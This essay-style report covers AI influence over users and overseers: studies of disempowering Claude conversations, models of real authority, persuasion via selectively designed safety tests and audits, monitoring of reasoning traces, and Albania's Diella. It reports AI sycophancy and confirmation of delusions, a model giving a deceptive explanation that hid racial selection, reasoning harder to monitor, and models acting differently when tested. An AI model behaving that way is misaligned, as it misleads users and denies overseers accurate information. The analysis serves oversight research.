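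Evidence from real users is more limited and harder to interpret. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. The campaign raised engagement even after it ended. The evidence suggests that this happened because the recommender had learned from users' clicks during the campaign and kept showing them similar content. A researcher who saw only the clicks could easily have concluded that the campaign had changed what users wanted.

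Gauthier and colleagues report that people on X who switched to the ranked feed became 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, but their party loyalties did not measurably change. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that deeper identities may take much longer to shift than an experiment lasts. That may be true, but it is also possible that the feed cannot shift them at all, and only a longer experiment could show which explanation is right.

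### Relying on AI for personal judgement

People also hand over their judgement without anyone's encouragement, by asking an assistant whether they were right in a quarrel or what to say to a partner. Sharma and colleagues used AI models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They call users disempowered if their beliefs are inaccurate, or if their value judgements or actions don't fit their own values. With this definition, the researchers don't have to decide what people ought to want, and deferring to an adviser or losing a skill such as navigating by the stars doesn't count as disempowerment by itself.

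A single conversation rarely reveals a person's values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for distortion. When that potential was moderate or severe, they also looked for signs of actual distortion, such as regret.

| What the conversation could distort | What counted as severe | Share with severe potential | Share with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
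| Value judgements | The user systematically hands moral judgement to the AI | 0.01% to 0.076% | None detected |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% |

At 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000. The problem was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software development, the most common use. Claude usually caused the problem by agreeing with what the user already believed, and rarely by inventing things outright. It sometimes wrote romantic messages word for word, and users who had sent such messages later said things like "it wasn't me".

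Users mostly asked for this treatment. On value judgements, nearly all explicitly requested a verdict, and few argued with it. That makes it hard to call the AI's influence domination, but it is still influence, like a doctor's over patients who came voluntarily.

The finding that no value judgements had actually become distorted offers limited reassurance, because the method could detect such a change only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. Someone who had fully adopted the assistant's values would not recognise the change, so they would not report it, which is the problem Lukes started with.

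The percentages are also approximate. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, but there were only four levels, so a "severe" rating for a moderate case counted as close enough. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, worrying ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether this was because of a change in the assistant, in its users, or only in which users left ratings.

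Reliance on AI can grow from a single experience. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports two experiments in which people who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. This preference grew even among people who had not chosen the AI, although its support was better only for those who had. So at least some people came to want AI support more without getting better support from it. They made their choice straight after the conversation, however, and might have chosen differently a week later.

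### A test with the assistant taken away

Suppose the government gives 1,000 randomly chosen officials an AI assistant for six months and leaves another 1,000 without one. Before and after the six months, everyone rates from 0 to 100 how strongly they want repairs to come before new building. On average, the assistant's users shift 6 points towards repairs and the comparison group shifts 2. The government then takes the assistant away, and a month later the 4-point difference has shrunk to 1.

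effect at the end of six months = 6 − 2 = 4 points

share remaining a month later = 1 ÷ 4 = 25%

The assistant probably caused the 4-point difference, since it was assigned at random. The share of the effect that remained is smaller than the 36 to 42% that Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025, a month after a single persuasive conversation. This result therefore gives no evidence that six months of use changes preferences more durably than one such conversation.

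The remaining 1-point difference may not be real. If the officials' individual shifts have a standard deviation of 25 points, each difference between the groups has a margin of error of about 2.2 points. The 4-point difference is clearly above zero, but the true remaining difference could be anywhere from zero to about 3 points. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 4,800 officials in each group.

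A difference of 1 point can also arise in two ways. The users may have fallen back from 6 to 3 while the comparison group stayed at 2, so most of the effect wore off. Or the users may have stayed at 6 while the comparison group rose to 5, perhaps because everyone read the same report on building costs. In that case the assistant only brought forward a change that would have happened anyway. The government should therefore publish both groups' figures, not just the gap. It should also examine how far individual officials moved, since 50 officials out of 1,000 moving 20 points each would produce the same 1-point difference as all 1,000 moving 1 point each.

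As with X's ranked feed, switching the assistant off may not undo its effects, and other software may have learned from what the assistant's users clicked. The comparison group reads memos that those users wrote with the assistant's help, which could change what both groups want and make the effect look smaller than it was. A month's follow-up is also weak evidence about someone who has worked with such a system since leaving school.

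None of this yet shows that the assistant changed what officials want. They may already have wanted to house as many families as possible, and the assistant may have told them, correctly, that repairs house more families per pound. Giving a third group the same facts in a plain document would show how much effect the facts alone have. The government could also ask officials which plan they would prefer if both housed the same number of families at the same cost. A shift in their answers to that question would be better evidence that what they want has changed.

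To find out whether the change went against the officials' interests, the government could ask them at the start which kinds of influence they would accept. At the end it could show each of them what the assistant had suggested and left out, and ask whether they stood by their new view. If they rejected it, the government could call the influence harmful without a theory of their real interests. If they stood by it but had said at the start that they would object to this kind of influence, they would be in the same position as Bob. The experiment would have shown that the assistant changed them, but the government would still have to decide which of their two answers to respect.

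## Checking what overseers know without the AI

Every way of measuring an AI system's influence depends on overseers who can find out what the system is doing. An overseer is anyone responsible for approving, checking, correcting or shutting down the system. In the hypothetical housing ministry, the overseers include the minister, the officials who manage the contract and perhaps an outside auditor. They may all have some right to stop the system, but if most of what they know about it comes from the system itself or the company that sells it, they may never learn that they should stop it.

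### Expert officials and amateur masters

The same problem arises with human officials. Weber wrote in *Bureaucracy* that a political master facing trained officials is like an amateur facing experts, whether the master is a king, a parliament, an elected president or a whole people with the right to dismiss its officials. When Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, his officials ignored them as an amateur's passing ideas, and the decrees failed.

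Officials widen the gap in knowledge by keeping secrets. Weber accepted that diplomats and generals need some secrecy, but he thought officials defended it fanatically, far beyond such cases. They fought parliament's attempts to gather expert knowledge for itself, because a poorly informed parliament is powerless.

Weber thought an absolute monarch was in some ways worse off than a constitutional king, who hears public criticism of his officials and can use it to control them. The absolute monarch gets all his information from the officials themselves. Some rulers who feared their experts set up councils where the experts had to argue in front of each other. Weber also noticed that private firms know their own business better than officials do, because a firm loses money when it gets its facts wrong, while an official who publishes a wrong statistic usually loses nothing.

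Weber did not think that being indispensable makes anyone powerful. Slaves were indispensable in economies that ran on slave labour, but they did not rule. So a ministry is not under its AI system's control merely because it can no longer function without the system. Weber's officials had an advantage because they knew things their masters did not, and they wanted to keep it. An AI system may have no such motive. But a minister who can't read 10,000 letters a week depends on whoever summarises them, whether or not the summariser is hiding anything.

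### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents a mathematical model based on Weber's idea. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control of the decision, which often goes to whoever has the information. For example, a company's shareholders have formal authority over its board, but the top executives may dominate the board and may in turn approve whatever the divisions propose.

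In the model, a boss and a subordinate both try to find out which of several projects is best. The boss succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. A boss who succeeds chooses her own favourite. If only the subordinate succeeds, she accepts his proposal, because a blind choice would probably be worse. If neither succeeds, nothing happens. This gives

share of decisions the subordinate really makes = (1 − E) × e

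Suppose the minister understands 20% of grant decisions well enough to judge them independently, and the AI system has a recommendation in 90% of cases. The system then has real authority over 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of decisions, although the minister could legally overrule any of them.

Accepting the proposals is sensible as long as the two sides want roughly similar things. Suppose the system's proposals give the minister, on average, 70% of the best possible result. A minister who studies a file gets the whole of that result, and one who doesn't gets 0.7 × e of it, so

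gain from studying the file = 1 − 0.7 × e

The gain is 65% of what is at stake if the system has a proposal in half of all cases, and 34% if it has one in 95% of cases. A more capable system therefore gives the minister less reason to learn anything independently, even if its proposals are no closer to what the minister wants.

Aghion and Tirole found several other conditions that shift real authority to subordinates. Bosses with too many subordinates can't check each one's work. Urgent decisions leave no time to investigate, so examiners who get involved only once a thesis is finished usually have to accept it. When several bosses share responsibility, each may leave the checking to the others. An AI system that writes faster than officials can read creates at least the first two of these conditions.

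In the model, a subordinate whose aims differ enough from his boss's also has a reason to withhold information that would help her investigate, because she would use it to overrule him. Training could lead an AI system to withhold such information without planning to, for instance if users gave lower ratings to reports that raised awkward questions.

Two features of Aghion and Tirole's model favour the overseer. First, when one of the options would do real harm, the boss can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate shows her verifiable evidence that his proposal is not that option. Second, the model's argument against close supervision may not apply to AI. Close supervision discourages human subordinates from looking for good projects, so Aghion and Tirole conclude that the best organisations always keep their bosses somewhat overloaded. A civil servant whom the minister constantly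 overrules may well stop proposing things, but there is no obvious reason why software would, so checking it should take little more than officials' time.

Real authority is hard to measure. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often bosses overrule subordinates and correcting for proposals that subordinates never make because they expect a refusal. The ministry could estimate E, the share of the time that officials are well enough informed, more directly by planting errors in a sample of briefings and removing them before anyone acts. If officials catch 12 of 40 errors, E is about 30%, with a margin of error of about 14 points.

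### Using AI to oversee AI

The AI products that summarise housing files for officials can now also do much of the work of evaluating the AI system itself, which officials might have hoped to do independently. OpenAI advertises that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can research a subject online, draft summaries, analyse scientific data, and install and test software. A busy overseer could give it nearly every part of the evaluation.

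| What overseers get from the AI | What they could miss | A source that does not depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of the system's records | Complaints about the system itself | Officials read a random sample of complete records |
| Test results | Faults in areas the tests do not cover | An auditor writes and runs different tests on the same version |
| Code for monitoring the system | Actions that the code does not record | A separate log that another supplier keeps |
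| Safety research | A weak experiment that looks convincing | Another team repeats the experiment |

An overseer who relies only on a system's explanation of its decision can miss the real reason for it. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that had to predict who had committed a crime. It gave an elaborate explanation for choosing a particular suspect, but measurements showed that it had picked suspects by race.

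The number of overseers can also be misleading. If the contract manager, the auditor and a parliamentary committee all rely on the developer's test report, the ministry has three approvals based on a single source of information.

### A truthful test that misleads

An overseer can be misled even if every report is true. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, give the example of a prosecutor who chooses which investigation to run and must report the full result to a judge. The judge knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty, and convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. By choosing the right investigation, the prosecutor can get her to convict 60% of defendants.

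The same figures can illustrate a case in AI safety. Suppose a developer offers the ministry a new version of its system, and experience suggests that 30% of such versions are safe. The ministry's official approves a version if it is at least 50% likely to be safe. The developer chooses the test and must publish the result. It picks a test that all safe versions and 3/7 of unsafe versions pass.

Out of 100 versions, 30 are safe and 70 are unsafe. All 30 safe versions pass, and so do 70 × 3/7 = 30 unsafe ones. For a version that has passed,

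chance that it is safe = 30 ÷ (30 + 30) = 50%

This is just enough, so the official approves all 60. The other 40 versions fail, and all of them are unsafe. Nobody has made a false statement, and the official knows exactly how easy the test is.

| Test the developer chooses | Approved, out of 100 | Unsafe but approved | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| A test that only safe versions pass | 30 | 0 | 100 |
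| A test that all safe and 3/7 of unsafe versions pass | 60 | 30 | 70 |

The official makes 70 right decisions with the developer's test, the same number as with no test. The test contains real information, but the developer has designed it so that only the developer benefits.

There is a limit to how far this can go. A rational official's confidence has to average out at the 30% she started with, and here it does, since 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%. So

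highest possible approval rate = chance of safety ÷ confidence the official demands = 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 60%

An official who demanded 90% confidence would approve at most 33 of every 100 versions submitted (0.3 ÷ 0.9 = 33%), and about 3 of those would be unsafe. A bar of 50% implies that approving an unsafe version is no worse than rejecting a safe one, which few people would accept for a system that could do serious damage. Raising the bar is therefore a defence with little downside.

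The example rests on several assumptions:

- The official and the developer agree that 30% of versions are safe.
- The official knows what share of unsafe versions the test lets through.
- The developer reports the result honestly.
- The developer wants approval whether or not the version is safe.
- The official approves when the chances are exactly even.

The second assumption is probably the least realistic. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no other way of communicating with a rational, fully informed official could get the developer more than 60% of versions approved. A badly informed official could approve more. If she believed that only safe versions passed, when in fact every version did, she would approve all 100, including the 70 unsafe ones.

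*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* relaxes the assumption of honesty by letting an official report sometimes contain whatever the interested party wants. Suppose one test report in ten is a pass whether or not the version is safe. Then 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 70 = 34 unsafe versions pass along with the 30 safe ones, and a version that passes has only a 30 ÷ 64 = 47% chance of being safe. An official who did not know this would approve all 64, but one who did would reject everything, so the developer would need a stricter test to win any approvals.

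### Adding an independent audit

Kamenica and Gentzkow observe that a judge who sees the prosecutor's favourable result would gain from even a little more information. Suppose an independent auditor examines every version, catches 80% of the unsafe ones and never flags a safe one. If the developer keeps its old test, 30 unsafe versions pass it and the auditor catches 24 of them. The official then approves 36 versions, 6 of which are unsafe.

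But the developer can adapt by choosing an easier test, because a version that passes both checks is now 30 ÷ 36 = 83% likely to be safe, well above the 50% the official requires. It does best with a test that every version passes. The auditor then clears the 30 safe versions and 14 of the 70 unsafe ones. A cleared version is 30 ÷ 44 = 68% likely to be safe, so the official approves all 44.

Even after the developer adapts, the audit cuts approvals from 60% to 44% and unsafe approvals from 30% to 14%. The official no longer learns anything from the developer's own test and relies entirely on the auditor.

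A weaker audit can be useless. If the auditor caught only half of the unsafe versions, the developer could choose a test that 60 of the 70 unsafe versions passed. The auditor would then clear 30 of those 60, leaving the official no better off than before.

| Unsafe versions the audit catches | Approved, out of 100 | Unsafe but approved | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 60 | 30 | 70 |
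| 50% | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| 57% | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| 80% | 44 | 14 | 86 |
| 90% | 37 | 7 | 93 |

The audit helps only if it catches more than 4/7 (about 57%) of unsafe versions. Below that, the developer can cancel its effect by making the test easier. If the developer had to keep the original test, a weaker audit would also help. For example, catching half of the unsafe versions would cut unsafe approvals from 30 to 15.

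The break-even point also depends on how confident the official must be before she approves a version. If she required 90% confidence and understood the test, an audit that caught 80% of unsafe versions would make no difference, because the developer would again loosen its test until about 3 unsafe versions in 100 got through. The audit would still protect her from mistakes. For example, if she wrongly believed that only safe versions passed the developer's test, she would approve 14 unsafe versions with the audit and 70 without it.

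All this assumes that the 80% holds for the versions the developer submits, which may differ from the ones on which the auditor proved its methods. The auditor must also examine the system directly, because rereading the developer's test report can't reveal anything the report leaves out. And a real auditor would sometimes flag a safe version, so the ministry would lose some good software.

### Whether silence gives a developer away

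According to an older and more hopeful argument, an interested party can't gain by hiding things from a suspicious audience. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modelled a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but can't lie about them, perhaps because the buyer can verify them. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman does best to reveal everything.

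Suppose safety scores run from 1 to 10, all equally common, and developers can choose whether to publish theirs. If the ministry assumes a silent developer has the average score of 5.5, every developer with a 6 or more will publish. The silent ones now average 3, so those with a 4 or 5 publish too. That lowers the average to 2, and the developers with a 3 publish, followed by those with a 2. Only developers with a 1 have nothing to gain from publishing, so the ministry can infer their score from their silence.

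This argument has several weak points. If it held reliably, the ministry would hardly need an auditor, because it would only have to insist on verifiable evidence and assume the worst about any gaps.

One is that the ministry has to know there is something to withhold. Suppose half of all developers have never run the test, and the ministry can't tell which. Developers that scored 1 to 4 can then stay quiet and pass for untested, because silent developers average about 4.6. Those that scored 5 or more still publish. The problem is worse with an AI system's own summaries, since officials may have no idea what else it could have included.

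Milgrom also shows that if a buyer can take in only a few facts, the salesman can pick the most favourable ones. Suppose a mediocre system has an even chance of passing each of 20 unrelated tests, and the official has time to read three results. The developer can almost certainly find three passes to show her, since the chance of fewer than three is about 1 in 5,000. If she picked three tests at random instead, she would have a 1 in 8 chance of seeing only passes. A one-page briefing has the same weakness when the system chooses what goes on the page.

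Withholding information isn't always a sign of poor quality. *Silence is Safest* (2018) cites research finding that the top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings, and that the restaurants with the best hygiene ratings did not disclose them. An official who always treated missing information as a sign of a bad AI system would sometimes reject the best ones.

The most serious gap is that a developer can't disclose what it has chosen not to find out. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that their result stays the same if the prosecutor may conceal evidence, as long as the judge can verify what he presents and knows which investigation he carried out. An official who treats a withheld result as bad news can therefore force the developer to publish the result of an easy test, but she can't make it run a hard one that way. She could reasonably treat the lack of a hard test as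 bad news too if such a test existed and the developer could easily afford it, but for many of the properties people worry about in AI systems, nobody has built one yet.

### What the laboratories report

For the most capable models, the developer usually chooses the tests, runs them and interprets the results. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, after further evaluations, the company concluded that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. This finding committed OpenAI to stronger safeguards. A developer that cared only about approval, like the one in the example, would have avoided such a result, so real developers evidently have other motives too, perhaps including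 fear of an accident or a lawsuit.

OpenAI has also tightened its internal checks. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra lists an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends and can block it from internal use. Blocking a model would not show that the evaluation is strict, because even the very lenient test in the example fails 40 versions out of 100. To judge strictness, an outsider would need to know how many unsafe models pass.

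OpenAI also monitors everything such models do during development, including the reasoning they write out while working. This reasoning gives overseers a source of information besides the models' final answers.

This second source may be getting less reliable. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), Astra produced about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, but its written reasoning was harder to monitor under some adversarial conditions. Fewer flags can mean less misbehaviour or worse detection. If monitors used to catch 80 of 100 incidents, a drop to 40 flags could mean 50 incidents at the old detection rate or 100 incidents at half that rate. Astra may well have behaved better, since ordinary coding tasks may not resemble the adversarial conditions, but a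 count of flags can't show this. Models can also behave differently in tests than in normal use, a risk that Park and colleagues described and Transformer raised again about Astra.

A third possible source is the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Park and colleagues describe early attempts to build "lie detectors" that use these numbers to predict whether the model represents a sentence as true or false, regardless of what it writes. Such tools could be useful alongside other checks because they don't rely on the model's own account of what it is doing.

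However, if a developer reads its own model's activity, a ministry that buys the system gets a check that is independent of the model but not of the developer. Outside testing can be independent of both. Transformer reports that the AI Security Institute, a British government body, ran its own tests on Astra. Before relying on such a body, the ministry should ask it to test some models already known to be unsafe, alongside some safe ones, and report how many of each it flagged.

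## Judging whether people accept AI authority

An overseer may go along with an AI system even when she can see that it is wrong. Suppose the ministry's system recommends a housing grant for a town, and an official signs it although she would have turned it down. She may think that the system is right more often than she is. She may be sure that it is wrong but dread the paperwork of refusing. Or she may think that the decision belongs to the system, whatever her own opinion. Her signature looks the same in all three cases, but she treats the system as a legitimate authority only in the last.

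People's reasons for complying with an AI system affect how long they keep complying. If they rely on the system for its results, a run of bad recommendations will discourage them. If they comply to avoid the consequences of refusing, they will stop when those consequences become mild enough. But people who accept someone's right to decide put up with decisions they consider mistaken, as civil servants do when they carry out the policies of a minister they voted against. Legitimate power can therefore survive many errors, and its holder doesn't need a fresh reward or threat for every decision.

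### Counting overrides

Suppose the system makes 100 recommendations, 15 of them wrong, and officials override 5. Even if every override corrects an error,

errors that pass = 15 − 5 = 10

If only three of the five overrides correct errors, officials miss 12 of the system's 15 errors and reject two sound recommendations. Even if all five correct errors, two thirds of the system's errors get through.

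This is deference, because officials follow the system in cases where they would have decided differently had they judged carefully for themselves. The 5% override rate doesn't show this by itself. If the system had made only two errors, at least three of the five overrides would have been mistakes, and the officials would have deferred too little.

These figures also don't show why officials defer. To find out, the ministry could plant errors, as it would to measure how well informed its officials are, but under different conditions for three groups. One group handles 100 planted errors as usual, filling in a form for each override. A second group does the same but also sees an auditor's proof of each error. A third sees the proof and can override with one click. The results might look like this.

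| What officials get | Overrides, out of 100 known errors |
|---|---|
| No proof, and a form to fill in | 33 |
| Proof of the error, and a form to fill in | 70 |
| Proof of the error, and no form | 96 |

Giving officials proof adds 37 overrides, so in roughly that many cases they had trusted the system or failed to check it. Removing the form adds another 26, which suggests that the form had deterred officials from overriding the system. In the remaining four cases, officials may have believed that the system had a right to decide, or they may have been careless. With 100 cases in each group, the two differences have margins of error of about 13 and 10 points, so the split between these explanations is approximate.

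The ministry could also present the same mistaken decisions as the minister's. Officials would probably carry out many of them, perhaps after recording an objection, because a minister has the right to decide even when the decision is wrong. If they treated the system's known errors the same way, that would be good evidence that they see the system as legitimate.

### Tradition, charisma and law

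Weber identified tradition, charisma and law as the three grounds for legitimacy. Traditional authority rests on the belief that long-standing customs are sacred. People obey a hereditary chief, for example, because their parents obeyed his father. An AI system installed three years ago has no such past. It could acquire something similar if officials who had used it since their first day at work came to see consulting it as normal practice at the ministry, although they could consult it habitually without feeling a duty to obey it.

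Charismatic authority rests on devotion to someone whom followers regard as extraordinary, such as a prophet or a war hero. Weber thought it unstable because the leader has to keep proving himself, and a prophet whose miracles stop soon loses his followers. An AI system that proves theorems no human could prove might inspire this kind of awe. It would not have to be extraordinary in itself, since charisma depends on what followers see. But awe at a system's proofs gives people little reason to accept its view of which towns deserve houses.

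Under legal authority, people obey whoever holds an office under valid rules, and only within the limits of the office. An official follows the minister's instructions about grants but not her advice about marriage. Legal authority is the type most open to an AI system, because a parliament could pass a law assigning it certain decisions. But public office usually comes with liabilities. Parliament can question a minister, voters can remove her and a court can punish her. Software can follow the rules of an office, but someone else has to bear the penalties when it breaks them.

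In *The Legitimation of Power* (1991), the British political theorist David Beetham objected that Weber had made legitimacy too much a matter of what people happen to believe. On Weber's account, a good enough propaganda campaign could create legitimacy. Beetham asked instead whether people's own beliefs and actions justify the power, and set out three criteria for judging this.

| Beetham's criterion | What would meet it in the ministry | What stands in the way |
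|---|---|---|
| The power follows established rules | A law lets the system award small repair grants | Present law gives every grant decision to the minister |
| Both sides share beliefs that justify the rules | Officials and towns agree that the most accurate assessor should decide | Many of them also believe that whoever decides must answer for it |
| Those subject to the power express consent through their actions | Towns choose the system when they could have had a human assessor | Towns that apply because they have no other source of money have not consented |

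An AI system could meet all three criteria in a narrow technical matter, such as estimating repair costs, if the law allowed it and towns could opt out. The second criterion is the hardest to meet for the choice between towns, because people disagree about what would justify the choice. This criterion is also open to abuse. If officials had come to believe, through years of the system's briefings, that accuracy matters more than accountability, their beliefs would justify its power even though the system had helped to produce them.

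### Albania's AI minister

Albania has come closest to giving an AI system a public office. The system, Diella, began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the government's website for public services, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation*. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as the minister for public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services, and promised tenders completely free of corruption.

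Rama, who has often called Albania a country of cousins, argued that Diella would be impartial. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026) describes how the avatar made the same argument to critics from a screen in parliament, saying it had no relatives to favour or friends to reward. But Rama also told critics that he was not delegating final decisions to it. Members of the opposition asked whom the police would arrest if the AI minister made a mistake or helped a fraud, and suggested it would be the programmer.

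The opposition Democratic Party challenged Diella's appointment in court, arguing that the constitution reserves government office for real persons and that an algorithm cannot answer to citizens (Kosmo, *Albaniens KI-Ministerin vor Gericht*). The Constitutional Court rejected the challenge in October 2026, and the presidential decrees behind the appointment remain in force (Albanian Daily News, *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment*, 2026). But the court also stated that the use of AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers. Diella kept the title because it gave the system no powers, and the court found that the disputed provisions had no constitutional effect of their own to review.

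By then the promise of impartiality had also become less credible. In December 2025 prosecutors placed the director and deputy director of AKSHI, the state agency that runs Diella, under house arrest. They accuse the two of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group and taking kickbacks, and IntelliNews puts the assets ordered seized at more than €40 million. Anila Bisha, the actor who lent Diella her face and voice, sued the government in February 2026. She says her contract covered a digital assistant and nobody asked her about a minister, according to Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026). Rama had also joked in Berlin that Diella was his daughter and "very loyal to her father", which conflicts with the promise that she would judge tenders impartially.

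By Beetham's criteria, the rules give Diella a title but no right to decide. Rama appealed to the belief that contracts should not go to relatives, and his opponents appealed to the belief that an official must be answerable. Many Albanians probably share each of these beliefs. As for consent, Rama's party won an election in May 2025, before anyone had heard of an AI minister.

None of this shows whether Albanians would accept an AI system's decisions, because nobody outside the government can identify such a decision. In *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, AlgorithmWatch expected the software to choose winning bids at least in part, which would have set it apart from earlier AI candidates and councillors. But the IT expert Besmir Semanaj told DW that there is no public evidence that it makes decisions autonomously. The case is better evidence that a politician can benefit from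 a machine's reputation, and that this reputation then depends on the people who run the machine.

### Experiments and polls

Researchers have tested acceptance more directly by describing the same decision to different people and varying who makes it. In *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union* (2020), Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 people to judge decisions made by EU politicians, by an AI system, or by both together. Participants considered decisions by politicians alone the most democratic. They rated joint decisions as highly as the politicians' own on the fairness of the process and the quality of the results, but tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. For the ministry, this suggests that the public might accept a system that advises a minister, even if she approves nearly everything it recommends, but object to the same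 system deciding alone.

Support for AI authority can look much higher in surveys that compare AI with politicians. In *European Tech Insights 2021*, the Center for the Governance of Change at IE University in Spain found that 51% of Europeans favoured replacing some of their national members of parliament with an algorithm, although most British respondents opposed it. The result may reflect people's opinion of their politicians more than any willingness to be governed by an algorithm. The question was also hypothetical, so respondents did not have to live with the consequences of their answers.

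Whether people accept an AI system's authority also depends on what is being decided. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch review research in which people resisted algorithmic judgement most when the task seemed personal or moral, and less in technical matters where they valued objectivity. Housing grants involve both kinds of question. Officials might accept an AI system's estimate of what a new roof costs but object to its judgement on whether families or pensioners should come first.

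In February and March 2026, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch ran an experiment on a related kind of acceptance, whether people think an AI system is a proper participant in politics. They asked 1,800 people in each of two countries, the United States and Britain, to name an issue they cared about. Participants then read about a campaign on the other side of that issue that wanted to inform or persuade them in a conversation with either a human campaigner or a chatbot. They rated the idea on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows how ratings for a chatbot differed from those for a human.

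| What participants rated | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | None detected | None detected |
| Acceptability | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| Threat to their freedom | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Intention to avoid future campaign contact | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55 | +0.48 |

An open attempt to persuade raised the sense of threat much more than the chatbot did, by 0.87 points in the United States and 0.79 in Britain. Using a chatbot had a larger effect than persuasive intent on whether people agreed that campaigns should not operate this way. So people seem to object to persuasion mainly because it feels like pressure, and to AI mainly because they think it doesn't belong in campaigns. The researchers had expected the penalty for a persuasive chatbot to exceed the sum of the two separate penalties, but found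 no sign of this. In Britain, the combined penalty was smaller than the sum on four of the six measures.

The most telling result, in the first row, is that people found the chatbot less acceptable but were just as willing to talk to it, though they were not keen on either kind of conversation. Disapproval therefore may not stop people from using an AI system, and use is poor evidence of approval. The participants only imagined the encounter, and a campaign that wants a conversation asks much less of people than a ministry that makes a decision. Still, officials could easily think it improper for software to steer grants and use it every morning anyway.

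General opinion of AI is poor, at least in the United States. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought development was too slow. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) found more negative than positive views in all five surveys it compared. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

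Given these polls, most Americans are unlikely to accept an AI system's right to govern them soon. The polls are weaker evidence about attitudes within a single office. People who distrust "AI" may make an exception for the product they use at work, just as voters who despise politicians may like their own representative. And if Hume was right that a government can rest on the opinion of a few well-placed people, the attitudes of a minister and her senior officials could matter more than a national average.

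### The dispute among AI leaders

In November 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies publicly argued about whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent AI (systems far more capable than any human). In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely give authority to such systems. People who hold this view often argue that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. They apply the same reasoning to curing diseases and preventing disasters.

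Mills linked this view to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives or safety are at stake. Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote after an Anthropic breakthrough in mathematics: "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said: "I want people to have the agency over the future." He called curing cancer in exchange for losing all control over the future "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

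In a reply reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have always claimed that it decides better and faster than democracy, but that even if they were right, society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He rejected government by AI for the same reason. He considered automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, a separate question, on which his views were mixed. He accused some rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Castro (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Axios stood by its report.

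The named executives agree on the right to decide. Amodei's argument is also the right reply to the argument from self-driving cars, because a good safety record is a reason to use a system but does not entitle it to rule. His distinction between governing and doing tasks is harder to apply in practice. Summarising a file and recommending a grant are both tasks. But when officials approve 95 recommendations in 100, those tasks together amount to a good part of the ministry's policy, even though nobody decided to hand that policy over.

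OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay by Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, describes how people could give up control to AI across a whole economy. The views are Ball's own, not the company's. He imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than human competitors, even those with AI to help them. If human involvement only slows the company down, its owners have a strong incentive to stop interfering, and competition pushes every other company to do the same. Ball told Axios that the expectation that people will lose control is "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", though not everyone who holds it welcomes it.

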